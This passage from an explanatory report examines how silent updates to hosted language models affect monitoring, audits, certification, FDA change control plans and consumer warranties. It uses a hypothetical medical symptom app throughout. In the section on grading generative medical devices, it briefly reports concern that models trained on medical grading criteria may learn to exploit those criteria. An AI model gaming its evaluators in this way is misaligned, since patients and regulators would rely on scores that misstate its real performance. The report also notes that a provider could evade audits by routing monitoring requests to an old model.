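The published method also uses five prompts with three requests each, but it averages the size of the differences instead of counting uniform answers. It scored 0.90 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The closest text-only competitor scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year. The method's main limit is that some models have no suitable prompts, or none that are easy to find. A search of 131 mostly inexpensive endpoints found at least one suitable prompt for 78% of them.

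In a live trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints every day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. Two others may reflect a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model. The researchers could not link the remaining five to any announcement.

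### What a detected change cannot prove

A positive test shows that the answers probably come from a different distribution. As Chishti and colleagues note, behaviour can change because of new weights, a new safety policy, the serving system or ordinary randomness. A good test makes randomness an unlikely explanation but can't separate the other causes, some of which are trivial. On one endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, the words changed while the probabilities stayed the same, which they attributed to a superficial change in how the software converted tokens into text.

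Such a result is easy to overinterpret. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 judged the work of AI agents that adapt to feedback. The measured link between the judge's preferences and the agents' behaviour averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026. In June, with the same protocol and model name, it was exactly zero in all eight runs. The paper calls a silent model update "the only plausible explanation".

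The difference is far too large for chance, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because OpenAI could have kept the weights and changed a filter or the serving software. A result of exactly zero in every run might even mean that a small change in answer format had stopped the experiment from detecting the effect. The paper acknowledges that one case doesn't establish a general law.

The legal consequences of a change depend on its cause. M's customers could learn from a test that something changed around 18 January 2027, but not whether it was the filter, the weights or the hardware.

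The test might also miss the filter. If the filter blocks only questions about dangerous doses of medicine, M will reply to the letter "x" as before. A dishonest provider could also evade the test by recognising the monitoring requests and sending them to the old model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a related trick, in which the provider substitutes another model for only some requests. Its test compares the API with a trusted copy of the model that the auditor runs, so the auditor needs its weights.

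A detected change may not matter to users either. Log-probability tracking can pick up a single step of fine-tuning, which will rarely affect the quality of medical advice. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) objects more broadly that such tests show only whether two models differ, and every useful update makes them differ. It proposes that the developer declare in advance which kinds of request an update should affect. The developer would publish a hash of this declaration, so that any later alteration could be detected, and an audit would then measure how much the model's behaviour changed on other kinds of request. For example, an update meant to correct M's advice on migraines should not change its answers about chest pain.

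For now, the cheap tests work best as an alarm. Chauvin and colleagues recommend running them often and starting a fuller investigation when one detects a change. The app maker could check M every hour for a few dollars a year at most, and repeat its expensive test of medical advice only after an alarm or an announced update.

### Update opacity

Even people who know when a model changed may not understand why its answers are different. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley named this problem update opacity. It occurs when experts who inspect a model can't, in general, explain why the current version responds to an input differently from the previous one. Suppose the symptom app used to tell people with a certain kind of chest pain to see a doctor within a week, but since 1 March has told them to call an ambulance. A cardiologist may be able to say which advice is better without knowing what in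 the new weights caused the change.

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) argues that the harm from an update comes from users relying on what they learned about the earlier version. A doctor who has worked with a system for a year knows roughly when to trust it and which of its warnings are usually false. This knowledge is an informal test result, and an update can make it out of date, as it can a formal one. The doctor may go on discounting a type of warning that the new version gets right.

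The information that users need may not exist, because nobody kept the old version or logged what changed. It may exist in technical documents that a doctor using the model never sees. Or the doctor may have the documents but lack the time to read them during an emergency, or the technical knowledge to use them. Longer release notes would therefore solve only part of the problem.

Many smaller changes fall outside the AI Act's test for substantial modifications, even though they can make earlier test results inaccurate. For example, an update might make a hospital's system more accurate overall but slightly less accurate for patients over 80. That change may stay within the limits of the original assessment, but doctors on a geriatric ward would still need to know about it.

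Ferrario and Hatherley propose notifying users only of changes large enough to affect how they should rely on the system, because users would soon ignore notices about every change. Ferrario and Hatherley also see promise in designing updates that keep behaviour the same where continuity matters. That would protect what users have learned, but it could also preserve old mistakes, so somebody has to decide which behaviour is worth keeping.

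Thresholds would not remove update opacity in Hatherley's strict sense. The cardiologist would know that the advice on chest pain had changed, and perhaps how often, but not why. Knowing that much may be enough to decide whether to trust the app.

### Renewed testing under the EU Code of Practice

The EU has a more formal arrangement for the most powerful models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that providers can follow to show compliance with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may also choose other methods. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026.

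The Code's chapter on safety and security covers only models with systemic risk. It would apply to M if M's provider has signed, but not to the symptom app. A signatory sets out its safety case for a model in a document called the Model Report. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the Code calls for two levels of testing:

| When | What the provider does |
|---|---|
| At appropriate trigger points, from the model's conception until after its release | Lighter evaluations |
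| Before placing the model on the market | Full assessment of systemic risks and safeguards |
| Before updating the Model Report | Full assessment again |

The provider must also monitor the model after release. Under this arrangement, a full assessment can become due without a new model, which avoids one difficulty with rules that count from a release date. For example, if M's provider updates the Model Report to cover the new weights of 1 March 2027, it must first reassess the risks.

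Much then depends on which changes require an updated report. Abraham and Bucknall criticise the AI Act and the Code for using terms such as "material" change without clearly defining when a provider must disclose a change or retest. A provider could reasonably treat the filter of 18 January as an improvement that leaves its safety case intact. Outsiders would struggle to challenge that judgement because they may not know the filter exists.

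The Code can also change. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and that a signatory may withdraw at any time. The review covers the Code's text and doesn't set a date for retesting any model. A provider that withdraws must still meet the AI Act's requirements another way.

In the running example, the injured user follows the app's advice on 15 September 2027, three months after the app maker fine-tuned M. The provider's assessments cover M as the provider supplies it, and the app maker doesn't have a model provider's duties. Even with full compliance, there may be no test results for the version that gives the harmful advice, unless the app maker tests it voluntarily or under another law.

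## Audit certificates, and approval of changes in advance

When a regulator or customer wants proof that a product passed its tests, the company usually shows an audit report or a certificate. Most of these have a fixed term, which limits how old the evidence can get. Whether one stays valid after an update depends on whether it covers the product, one exact version of it, or only the way the company works.

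| Scheme | What it attests to | Usual term | Change that ends it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City bias audit | How often a hiring tool selects people from different groups | One year | None |
| AI Act certificate | That a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements | Up to four or five years | A substantial modification, or withdrawal by the body that issued it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | That an organisation has a working system for managing AI | Three years, with yearly checks | A serious failure of the management system |
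| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Whether a large developer follows the state's rules on safety frameworks | One year | None |
| FIPS 140 | That one version of an encryption module met the standard | Usually five years | Almost any change to the module |
| Common Criteria | That one version of a product met its stated security claims | Usually five years | A major change |

### New York City's one-year audit

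New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that screen applicants with automated tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias. Facchini notes that the audit result serves as evidence for up to a year, on the unstated assumption that the tool behaves much the same throughout.

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The employer must publish the ratios, but the law sets no minimum, so a low ratio doesn't by itself stop the employer from using the tool.

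Suppose a New York employer uses a hiring tool built on M, and an auditor finishes testing it on 15 December 2026. M's provider replaces the weights 76 days later, on 1 March 2027. The employer can rely on the audit for another 289 days. If the new weights cut the selection rate for women to 24%, their ratio falls to 0.60, but the employer's website can keep showing 0.75 until December.

The rules that the city adopted in 2023 also require employers to publish the tool's "distribution date". The rules define this as the day the employer began using the tool, so updating the model doesn't change it. Auditors must generally work from records of past decisions, so an audit of a tool that runs on a hosted model may combine results from several versions, none of which the employer still uses.

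A fixed term has practical advantages. An inspector can check a date without understanding the model, and an employer can't avoid the next audit by arguing that an update was minor. The yearly audit also takes place even if nobody has noticed a change in the model.

### Certificates under the AI Act

Article 44 of the AI Act limits certificates to four years for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and to five for systems that are regulated products or their safety components. The certificates come from notified bodies, which are independent organisations that member states have approved to assess products. These bodies can renew a certificate after reassessing the system, and can suspend or withdraw it if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider doesn't correct the problem in time.

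Many high-risk systems will never have such a certificate. For most uses on the Annex III list, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system and no notified body takes part. The four-year limit doesn't apply to this self-assessment, which the provider has to repeat only if it substantially modifies the system.

When a notified body does examine a system's technical documentation, Annex VII requires the provider to tell that body about any change that could affect compliance, whether the provider planned the change or learned of it some other way. The second case fits a company that builds on somebody else's hosted model, though the company can report an unannounced update only after discovering it. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

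The Act's exception for planned learning lets a provider have some changes assessed at the start. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the provider must give about these changes. It also finds no direct equivalent of "substantial modification" in the EU's medical device law, and describes the American system of change plans as the most developed regulatory model available.

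### Audits of the company

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and how it controls changes. A certificate under the standard covers the company's management of AI, not whether any of its models is accurate, fair or safe. A provider could replace every model it sells and keep its certificate, as long as it followed its own procedures. A customer who sees the certificate on the website of M's provider on 2 March 2027 has some reason to think that somebody reviewed the new weights, but no evidence of how they perform.

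The audits that Illinois will require are also about the company. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that a developer that first qualifies as large after that date will have 90 days before the duty begins. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings.

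The auditor can still examine model updates indirectly. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a modified model needs a new transparency report. An auditor could apply that method to a list of the year's updates and find that the developer should have reported one of them. The finding might come many months after the update, but it would give developers a reason to apply their methods honestly.

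Outsiders may learn less than the auditor, because the developer publishes a summary and a copy of the report from which it may remove trade secrets and security information. DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see the full version. The developer must keep that version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The law doesn't tie this period to a particular model, so on a literal reading the five years begin only when the developer no longer deploys any frontier model. Replacing one model's weights would not start them.

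### Certified or patched

Computer security programs have certified changing products for decades. FIPS 140 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that encrypts data. Federal agencies must generally use modules validated under it to protect sensitive information. A laboratory tests a module, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Canadian partner then list the module's name, exact version and tested computing environments.

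If the vendor later fixes a security hole, the certificate does not cover the repaired version. The vendor can apply to have that version validated, and NIST has a shorter procedure for fixes to publicly known vulnerabilities. Until validation is complete, users have to choose between a certified version with a known hole and a repaired version without a certificate.

Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, documents this choice for its customers. Its "fips" service installs the validated modules, while "fips-updates" adds later security patches that NIST has not yet validated. Once a machine has used "fips-updates", Canonical's software does not allow it to switch to "fips".

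A rule this strict would remove any doubt about which version of a language model a laboratory had tested. But if the certificate covered the filters as well as the weights, the provider would lose the certificate each time it blocked a new way of getting round the model's safety rules. Certifying only the weights would let the provider respond to attacks quickly, but it would also let the provider change the model's behaviour considerably without losing the certificate.

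Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating products such as firewalls and smart cards, is more flexible. Its certificates also name a version, but after a change the developer can submit an impact analysis that lists what it altered and how this affects the security features the laboratory evaluated. If the certification body agrees that the effects are minor, it extends the certificate to the new version without a full evaluation. A major change requires re-evaluation, though the laboratory can reuse some earlier work.

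This works because developers of ordinary software can usually trace what a change affects. If a firewall's developer rewrites the help screen, the code that filters traffic can stay unchanged. Retraining a language model doesn't allow this separation, so an impact analysis of new weights would have to rely on tests of behaviour. Impact analysis would suit some system-layer changes better, because the provider can at least identify the filter or instruction it altered.

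### The FDA's change plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that diagnoses disease. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. A significant later change generally requires a new submission, so a maker that wants to keep retraining its AI software could have to file one for every significant update.

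In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The agency explained how this works for AI in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025 with the same three-part structure. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, stresses that the plan is optional. The plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission.

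The first part is the description of modifications. The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes, each of which it can test. It states whether software will make each change automatically or a person will approve it, how often it expects to update the device, and whether every device will get the same updates. A plan can allow a device to adapt to the patients at one hospital, so two hospitals may have different versions under a single authorisation. All the changes must stay within the device's intended use.

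The second part is the modification protocol. For each change, it covers four subjects:

- **Data:** how the manufacturer will collect new data and keep the test data separate from the training data.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the system may change, and what will prompt the manufacturer to retrain it.
- **Performance:** which tests it will run, and which results count as a pass.
- **Release:** how it will install the update, inform users and monitor the device afterwards.

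The manufacturer sets the pass marks before it makes the change. If an update fails and the manufacturer cannot trace the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan, it must record the result and may not release the update. The tests compare each new version with the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original would show the total loss from a series of small declines.

The third part is the impact assessment, which sets out the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the protocol limits the risks. It also covers the combined effects of the changes. For example, a skin-lesion program might work well with a new camera or after retraining, but make more mistakes when both changes are made together.

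The manufacturer can release an update without returning to the FDA if the plan lists the change and the manufacturer made and tested it as the protocol requires. If the manufacturer releases a significant change that fails either condition, the FDA would generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and could seize it or seek a court order.

The FDA also recommends that manufacturers tell users when a device has a change plan and describe each update, for instance in a version history. Some manufacturers get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally authorised, even if the older device has since been updated under the plan.

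### One update inside the plan and two outside

One of the FDA's examples is software for intensive care that sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so the ones below are invented.

Suppose the original version detects 92% of emergencies, which is its sensitivity, and gives a false alarm in 10% of stable periods. The plan allows retraining if false alarms fall significantly and the manufacturer can show that sensitivity is no more than 2 percentage points below the original. Because a test result is partly chance, the whole 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity must lie above −2 points. If p₀ is the old sensitivity, p₁ the new one, and n the number of emergencies in each version's test, the interval is approximately:

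(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n]

With 5,000 emergencies in each test, three possible updates give these results:

| Update | False alarms | Sensitivity | Interval for the change, in points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining A | 7% | 91.5% | −1.6 to +0.6 | Inside the plan |
| Retraining B | 5% | 90.5% | −2.6 to −0.4 | Outside, because it fails the sensitivity test |
| New function that predicts instability before it begins | 10% | 92% | −1.1 to +1.1 | Outside, because the plan doesn't list it |

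With only 1,000 emergencies in each test, the interval for retraining A would run from −2.9 to +1.9, and the same measured result would fail. A manufacturer that wants to make many small updates therefore needs a lot of test data.

Retraining B halves the number of false alarms, and some hospitals might well prefer it. The manufacturer cannot release it under the plan, but can still apply to the FDA for permission. The new function, which comes from an FDA example, needs a new submission even though the old scores haven't worsened, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

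An update can also fall outside the plan because the test has changed. In another FDA example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it as planned but has to use a different reference standard (the source of the correct answers). The FDA requires a new submission for that update, however good the results are.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update, made under an authorised plan, that followed much the same pattern. The updated software, Fibresolve, helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the targets set for the original for sensitivity and for specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test sets. The protocol also required checking that the new version did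 no worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

### How many devices have a plan

Most AI devices have no change plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. The radiology panel reviewed 15 of the 28. Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* counted 30 plans among that year's 295 clearances, or about 10%. The two counts may define AI devices differently, so the lower percentage doesn't prove that interest fell.

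RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues reached the same conclusion for 2023 to 2025 and called it a "missed opportunity". But manufacturers may have sensible reasons for doing without a plan. *AEGIS* reports that more than 1,500 AI devices had been authorised by June 2026 and that manufacturers generally lock them after authorisation. A company that rarely changes its software gains little from the extra work of writing a plan. Others may not yet know what they will want to change, so they cannot write a specific plan.

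The counts don't show what each plan permits, but the FDA's six examples give some idea of what the agency will accept. In all six, the planned change is a better score, faster processing, more compatible equipment or a closer fit to one group of patients. Each device's basic task stays the same, and none of the examples is a chatbot.

### Can a plan cover a general-purpose model?

*FDA Perspective* (Guerrieri, 2025), a set of FDA slides on generative AI for mental health, lists among its open questions how specific the planned modifications can be "given the nature of the technology" and what limits a plan should place on automatic updates.

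Part of the problem is grading the tests. A lung scan has a correct diagnosis, but a conversation about depression can go well in many ways, so developers often have another language model grade the answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no standards for these automated judges. It raises particular concern about manufacturers that use a judge to choose which changes to make, since models trained on medical grading criteria may learn to exploit those criteria. It proposes an independent clinical evaluation of each change chosen this way. According to the same paper, a 2026 FDA discussion paper suggests retesting modified generative devices on benchmarks but doesn't specify what evidence such a change would need.

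A general-purpose model such as M is even harder to cover with a change plan. The plan begins with an intended use and an assessed version of the product. Schnurr observes that general-purpose systems usually lack this starting point, because no conformity assessment has defined their purpose. The list of changes is also hard to write. "Further training to improve reasoning" is too vague to test, and a precise list of improvements would leave out most of what retraining might alter.

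M's provider could instead agree to run a large set of tests after every update. Suppose it chooses 200, and each has a 5% chance of indicating a decline when nothing has got worse. A harmless update would fail ten tests on average. If the tests were independent and the plan required M to pass them all, the provider could almost never release an update. The plan could allow a few failures, but somebody would have to decide beforehand which losses were acceptable. For example, they would have to decide whether better computer code could make up for worse medical advice in Swahili. The tests would also miss any fault nobody had thought to test for.

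Some of the method transfers. A provider could keep a fixed baseline and a secret test set, and commit in advance to withholding any update that scores below a stated minimum on tests for a few known dangers. A regulator that approved such a plan would be accepting the model's behaviour only on those dangers.

Change plans are much better suited to an app with one purpose. The maker of the symptom app could list "replace the underlying model with a newer version" as a planned change, and require each new version to recognise at least 97% of emergencies in a fixed set of cases. However, the FDA's method assumes that the manufacturer tests an update before releasing it. When an app calls an alias, the model's provider controls the timing, and can release new weights to the app's users before the app maker has tested them. Facchini sees the same mismatch in audits, which assume that the organisation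 responsible for a system also decides when it changes.

### The new weights of 1 March 2027

The next table applies each approach to M's new weights. FIPS 140 and Common Criteria don't cover language models, so their rows are based on a hypothetical AI certificate with similar rules.

| Approach | Effect of the new weights |
|---|---|
| New York City | The employer can use its audit of 15 December 2026 until 15 December 2027 |
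| AI Act | The app has no certificate under the Act to lose, because the rules for medical devices don't apply until August 2028 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The provider keeps its certificate if it followed its procedures |
| Illinois | No audit is due until 2028, but a transparency report is due if the weights make M a substantially modified model |
| Certificate on the FIPS 140 model | It doesn't cover the new weights |
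| Certificate on the Common Criteria model | The provider submits an impact analysis, and the change is probably major |
| FDA change plan for the app | The change is inside the plan only if the app maker listed it and the new weights passed the tests before release |

The last result depends on how the app calls M. Suppose its maker sells the app in the United States as an authorised device, with a plan that allows the maker to change the underlying model. If the app calls the alias, its users start getting answers from untested new weights on 1 March, and the app is outside its plan from that day, even if those weights later pass every test.

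If the app maker has pinned the old snapshot, the app doesn't change on 1 March. The app maker can run its tests in March and April and switch to the new weights on, say, 3 May. M and the app would then have different update dates, and the app maker would have a record of when the app changed. The app maker would still need to finish its tests before the old snapshot was withdrawn. If M's provider gave 60 days' notice and the tests took 90, the app maker would have to suspend the app for a month or run it on weights that it had not finished testing.

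## Warranties on a product that keeps changing

Certificates and change plans give regulators and cautious customers evidence about a product, while a warranty gives the buyer a promise they can enforce even if nobody has tested the product. A traditional warranty covers the condition of goods on the day the seller delivers them, and the time limit for claims runs from that day. If a kettle stops working after two years, the buyer has to show that the fault was already there on delivery.

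This rule doesn't fit a subscription to the symptom app. The app maker supplies something new each time the app answers a question, so the app can be good in December and poor in March even if the December version had no hidden fault. American, EU and British law each handle this differently.

### Four years from delivery

Almost every US state has adopted Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales of goods. Under North Carolina's version of section 2-725, *Statute of limitations in contracts for sale*, a buyer must sue within four years of the breach. A breach of warranty normally occurs when the seller tenders delivery (makes the goods available to the buyer), and the time runs even if the buyer doesn't know about the fault. The contract can shorten the period to as little as one year but cannot extend it.

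A warranty that "explicitly extends to future performance of the goods" is an exception if the buyer can only discover the breach by waiting for that performance. The four years then run from the day the buyer discovers the breach or should have discovered it. A promise that a battery holds ten hours of charge describes the battery at delivery, so the exception doesn't apply. But if the seller promises that the battery will still hold ten hours after six years, and it fails that test in year six, the buyer has until year ten to sue.

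### Whether a hosted model is "goods"

Article 2 covers goods, which are roughly movable things. A customer of a hosted model never receives the weights. OpenAI's Services Agreement, its standard contract for business customers, grants only a limited right to use the services and transfers no ownership. This arrangement looks more like a service than a sale, although a subscriber may see little difference between a chatbot and a program bought on a disc.

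If a court treats the subscription as a service, section 2-725 doesn't apply directly, and the state's general contract law sets the time limit. The court could still apply the section's four-year limit by analogy, but it would have to decide what counts as delivery, because delivery starts the four years. If delivery is the first login, an update never restarts the period. If every answer is a delivery, each answer has its own four-year period, and the model's release date doesn't matter.

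Britain had the same uncertainty. The official explanatory notes to the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* describe a government-commissioned research paper that found it unclear whether digital content was goods, services or something else. Consumers therefore couldn't tell what rights they had if it was faulty. Parliament responded by making digital content a separate category with its own consumer rights.

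### Conformity throughout the subscription

The EU's rules are in *Directive (EU) 2019/770 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which member states have had to apply since January 2022. It covers digital content and services that a trader supplies to a consumer for money or, in many cases, for personal data. It doesn't protect businesses, so the app maker can't use it against M's provider. It excludes healthcare but covers health apps that people can get without a health professional prescribing or providing them, so it protects the symptom app's subscribers.

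For a single act of supply, such as an e-book download, the Directive largely keeps the traditional rule that the trader is liable for faults that exist at the time of supply. National law must keep the trader liable for at least two years. For continuous supply, such as a subscription, the service must conform to the contract for the whole supply period. The trader is liable for any fault that occurs or becomes apparent during that period, and national time limits must allow the consumer to claim for it.

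To conform, the service must match what the contract promises. It must also be fit for the usual purposes of such services and perform as well as a consumer can reasonably expect, taking the trader's advertising into account. The service may fall short of these ordinary expectations only if the trader tells the consumer about the specific shortcoming before the contract is made and the consumer accepts it expressly and separately. A general warning in the terms of service that answers may be wrong would not be enough.

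This doesn't make every wrong answer a breach. Consumers can't reasonably expect a language model never to make mistakes, so a subscriber would usually need evidence of a pattern of errors, or of one very serious failure. The Directive doesn't set an acceptable error rate.

The service must also match any trial version or preview that the trader offered before the contract. Someone who used the app in the closed preview of October 2026 and then subscribed could hold the app maker to the preview's standard. Under British law, a trial can also limit the consumer's claim, because someone who examined a trial version can't later complain of poor quality caused by a fault that a reasonable examination would have revealed.

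The trader must also supply any updates needed to keep the service in conformity, including security updates, and tell the consumer about them. A consumer who fails to install an update to a downloaded program can lose the right to complain. This rarely matters for a hosted service, because the company installs updates itself.

If there is a dispute about whether the app conformed at any time during the subscription, the app maker has to prove that it did. For a single download, that burden lasts one year. The subscriber still has to provide evidence that something is wrong, such as a saved series of bad answers. This rule makes sense when the app maker has the logs and the technical staff. It is harder on an app maker that runs on somebody else's model, because M's provider may hold the only record of the filter change of 18 January. The Directive gives the app maker a right of redress against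 whoever in the supply chain caused the fault, but leaves the conditions to national law.

### Changes the trader chooses to make

Some updates do more than keep a service up to standard. The app maker might switch to a cheaper model or remove a feature that few people use. Article 19 of the Directive allows such changes during a subscription if the contract permits them and gives a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the trader informs the consumer clearly.

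If the change harms the consumer's access to the service or use of it in more than a minor way, the trader must also give reasonable advance notice in a form that the consumer can keep, such as an email. The notice must describe the change, give its date and explain the right to leave. The consumer then has 30 days to end the contract without charge, counted from the notice or the change, whichever is later. For a harmful change on 1 March 2027, this gives the following dates:

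| When the subscriber receives notice | Last day to leave under Article 19 |
|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | 31 March 2027 |
| 10 March 2027 | 9 April 2027 |
| Never | Arguably none, because the 30 days have not started |

The trader can avoid this exit right by letting the consumer keep the unmodified service at no extra cost, as long as the old version still conforms. An app maker could do this by leaving existing subscribers on a pinned snapshot, but only until M's provider retired that snapshot.

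Silent updates are hard to reconcile with these rules, even when they do no harm. The duty to supply updates requires the trader to inform consumers about updates needed for conformity, and Article 19 requires the same for updates that go further. Neither rule specifies how much detail to give, so a brief message that the app has a new safety filter might be enough.

The maker of an app that calls an alias can't give advance notice of new weights it doesn't know about. It could argue that Article 19 doesn't apply, because the article covers changes by the trader and M's provider made this one. A court might answer that the app maker accepted such changes when it chose the alias. The argument hardly matters if the new weights make the app fall below the required standard, because the app maker is responsible for conformity whoever caused the fault. But it could decide a subscriber's case if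 the app has become noticeably worse, though it still meets that standard.

### Section 40 of the Consumer Rights Act

The UK's *Consumer Rights Act 2015* requires paid digital content to be of satisfactory quality, fit for any particular purpose the consumer has made known, and as the trader described it. Section 40 applies these requirements again when the trader or a third party modifies the content under a right in the contract. Because it mentions third parties, section 40 covers changes by M's provider more clearly than Article 19 does, which is useful for hosted models. The trader may improve features or add new ones, as long as the content still matches its description.

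Section 40 treats a claim about modified content as arising when the trader supplied the original, even if the original was fine. The explanatory notes confirm that the consumer has six years from first supply to bring the claim, however late the modification comes.

Suppose someone subscribes to the app on 1 December 2026 and is still on the same contract when an update on 1 March 2033 makes the app much worse. Under section 40, the time for suing over that update would have run out three months before the update. This problem doesn't arise if each renewal is a new contract with a new supply, so a court would need to examine how the subscription renews.

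Section 39 may offer a way round the problem. It applies when, after the first supply, the consumer sends digital content to a trader's facility and gets content back. The notes give online games and cloud software as examples, and a chatbot works in much the same way. The quality requirements apply to everything the facility transmits "on each occasion". Section 40's dating rule covers only claims under that section, so a subscriber could argue that a bad answer in 2033 is a fresh breach with its own six-year period for bringing a claim. This argument follows the wording closely, but the trader could reply that the dating rule would then have little effect on hosted products.

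British consumers also get less help proving a fault. If content proves faulty within six months of supply, the law presumes that it was faulty at the start, unless the trader shows otherwise or the presumption is incompatible with the nature of the content or the fault. A trader could use testing records from December to rebut the presumption without proving anything about the app's condition in March.

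Section 40 itself doesn't require traders to give notice before an update or to let consumers end the contract because of one. However, a trader can change the main characteristics it described before the sale only if the consumer expressly agrees. Courts can also assess whether a contract term that allows updates is fair.

### What AI companies promise business customers

The app maker is a business, so its protection against M's provider depends mostly on their contract. OpenAI's agreement of May 2025 warrants that the services will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation" for as long as the contract runs. This promise continues after delivery, so it suits a changing product better than the traditional warranty does. But it covers only what the documentation promises, and Facchini notes that providers can edit their documentation at any time. If the documentation doesn't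 promise a particular level of accuracy, a model's medical advice can get worse without the provider breaching the warranty.

Otherwise, OpenAI supplies the services "as is". It disclaims any other promise of quality or fitness for a purpose, as far as the law allows, and makes customers solely responsible for checking whether answers are accurate enough for their use. For beta services, which include previews and early access under its *Service Terms*, OpenAI accepts no liability and may make changes at any time without notice. A company that builds on a preview therefore has almost no warranty, even if its own customers are already paying.

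OpenAI may update the services, but must notify the customer if an update "materially reduces the Services functionality". The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must give 30 days' written notice. According to ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, the version dated 1 January 2026 has the same five-day limit. If M's provider used this clause and sent such a notice on Monday 1 March 2027, the app maker would have to decide by the following Monday, although it needs weeks to test new weights.

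The clause may not cover worse answers. A model that has become less accurate can still perform every function on the list, and the provider initially decides whether to send a notice. Leaving can also be expensive because, under the May 2025 text, any unpaid minimum spending commitment falls due when the agreement ends, unless the customer terminates for cause. It is unclear from the text whether a harmful update counts as cause.

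Other providers don't promise more stability. According to Facchini, Mistral warns customers that if they use an alias, changes may affect them without notice. Under Together AI's terms, third-party models are subject to the terms of the companies that supply them.

OpenAI's consumer terms contain similar disclaimers. ConductAtlas quotes a clause in which OpenAI does not warrant that the services will be uninterrupted or accurate. According to a ConductAtlas summary, the terms provide for 30 days' notice of material changes to the terms, and continued use counts as acceptance. That notice wouldn't cover a change of model. In the EU, a disclaimer can't remove a consumer's rights under the Directive.

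### What the US government has negotiated

Large customers can get better terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for US federal agencies, approved a version of OpenAI's agreement on 30 April 2026. It keeps the standard contract's warranty and five-day limit. But if OpenAI discontinues a service an agency has contracted for, the agency gets back the fees it has paid for the unused part. The federal version also drops the sentence that makes unpaid commitments due when the contract ends.

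The clause on modifications does not require the provider to announce a new model that leaves functionality intact. An agency could pay for a model in May and get answers from different weights in June, with no right to a refund as long as the service continued.

Under an earlier version of OpenAI's government terms, material updates to the company's policies applied only if the customer agreed, and using a new service counted as agreement. A similar clause for models would let an agency stay on the version it had tested until it accepted another. The provider would have to keep the old version running, so the clause would probably need an end date and an exception for urgent security fixes.

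### A subscriber whose app gets worse

Suppose a subscriber pays 120 dollars, euros or pounds on 1 December 2026 for a year of the symptom app. The app maker's website promises that the app can tell minor complaints from emergencies, and at first it does this well. After the new weights arrive on 1 March 2027, it tells almost everyone to see a doctor immediately, even about a mild cold. The result depends on which rule applies:

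| Rule | Did the app maker break its promise? | When the time for a claim starts |
|---|---|---|
| US sales law, ordinary warranty | No, because the app worked at delivery | There is no claim to date |
| US sales law, explicit promise about the whole year | Yes | When the subscriber discovers the fault or should have |
| EU Directive | Yes | National law decides, but must leave time to claim |
| UK, section 40 | Yes | 1 December 2026 |
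| UK, section 39, if it applies | Yes | Probably the day of each faulty answer |

The American subscriber's main problem is what the app maker promised, because more time to sue doesn't help if no promise was broken. A court could help by treating each month's access as a separate delivery. The app would then be defective when delivered on 1 March, and the subscriber would have until 1 March 2031 to sue. But if the app maker sells the app "as is", the subscriber may be able to rely only on the website's description.

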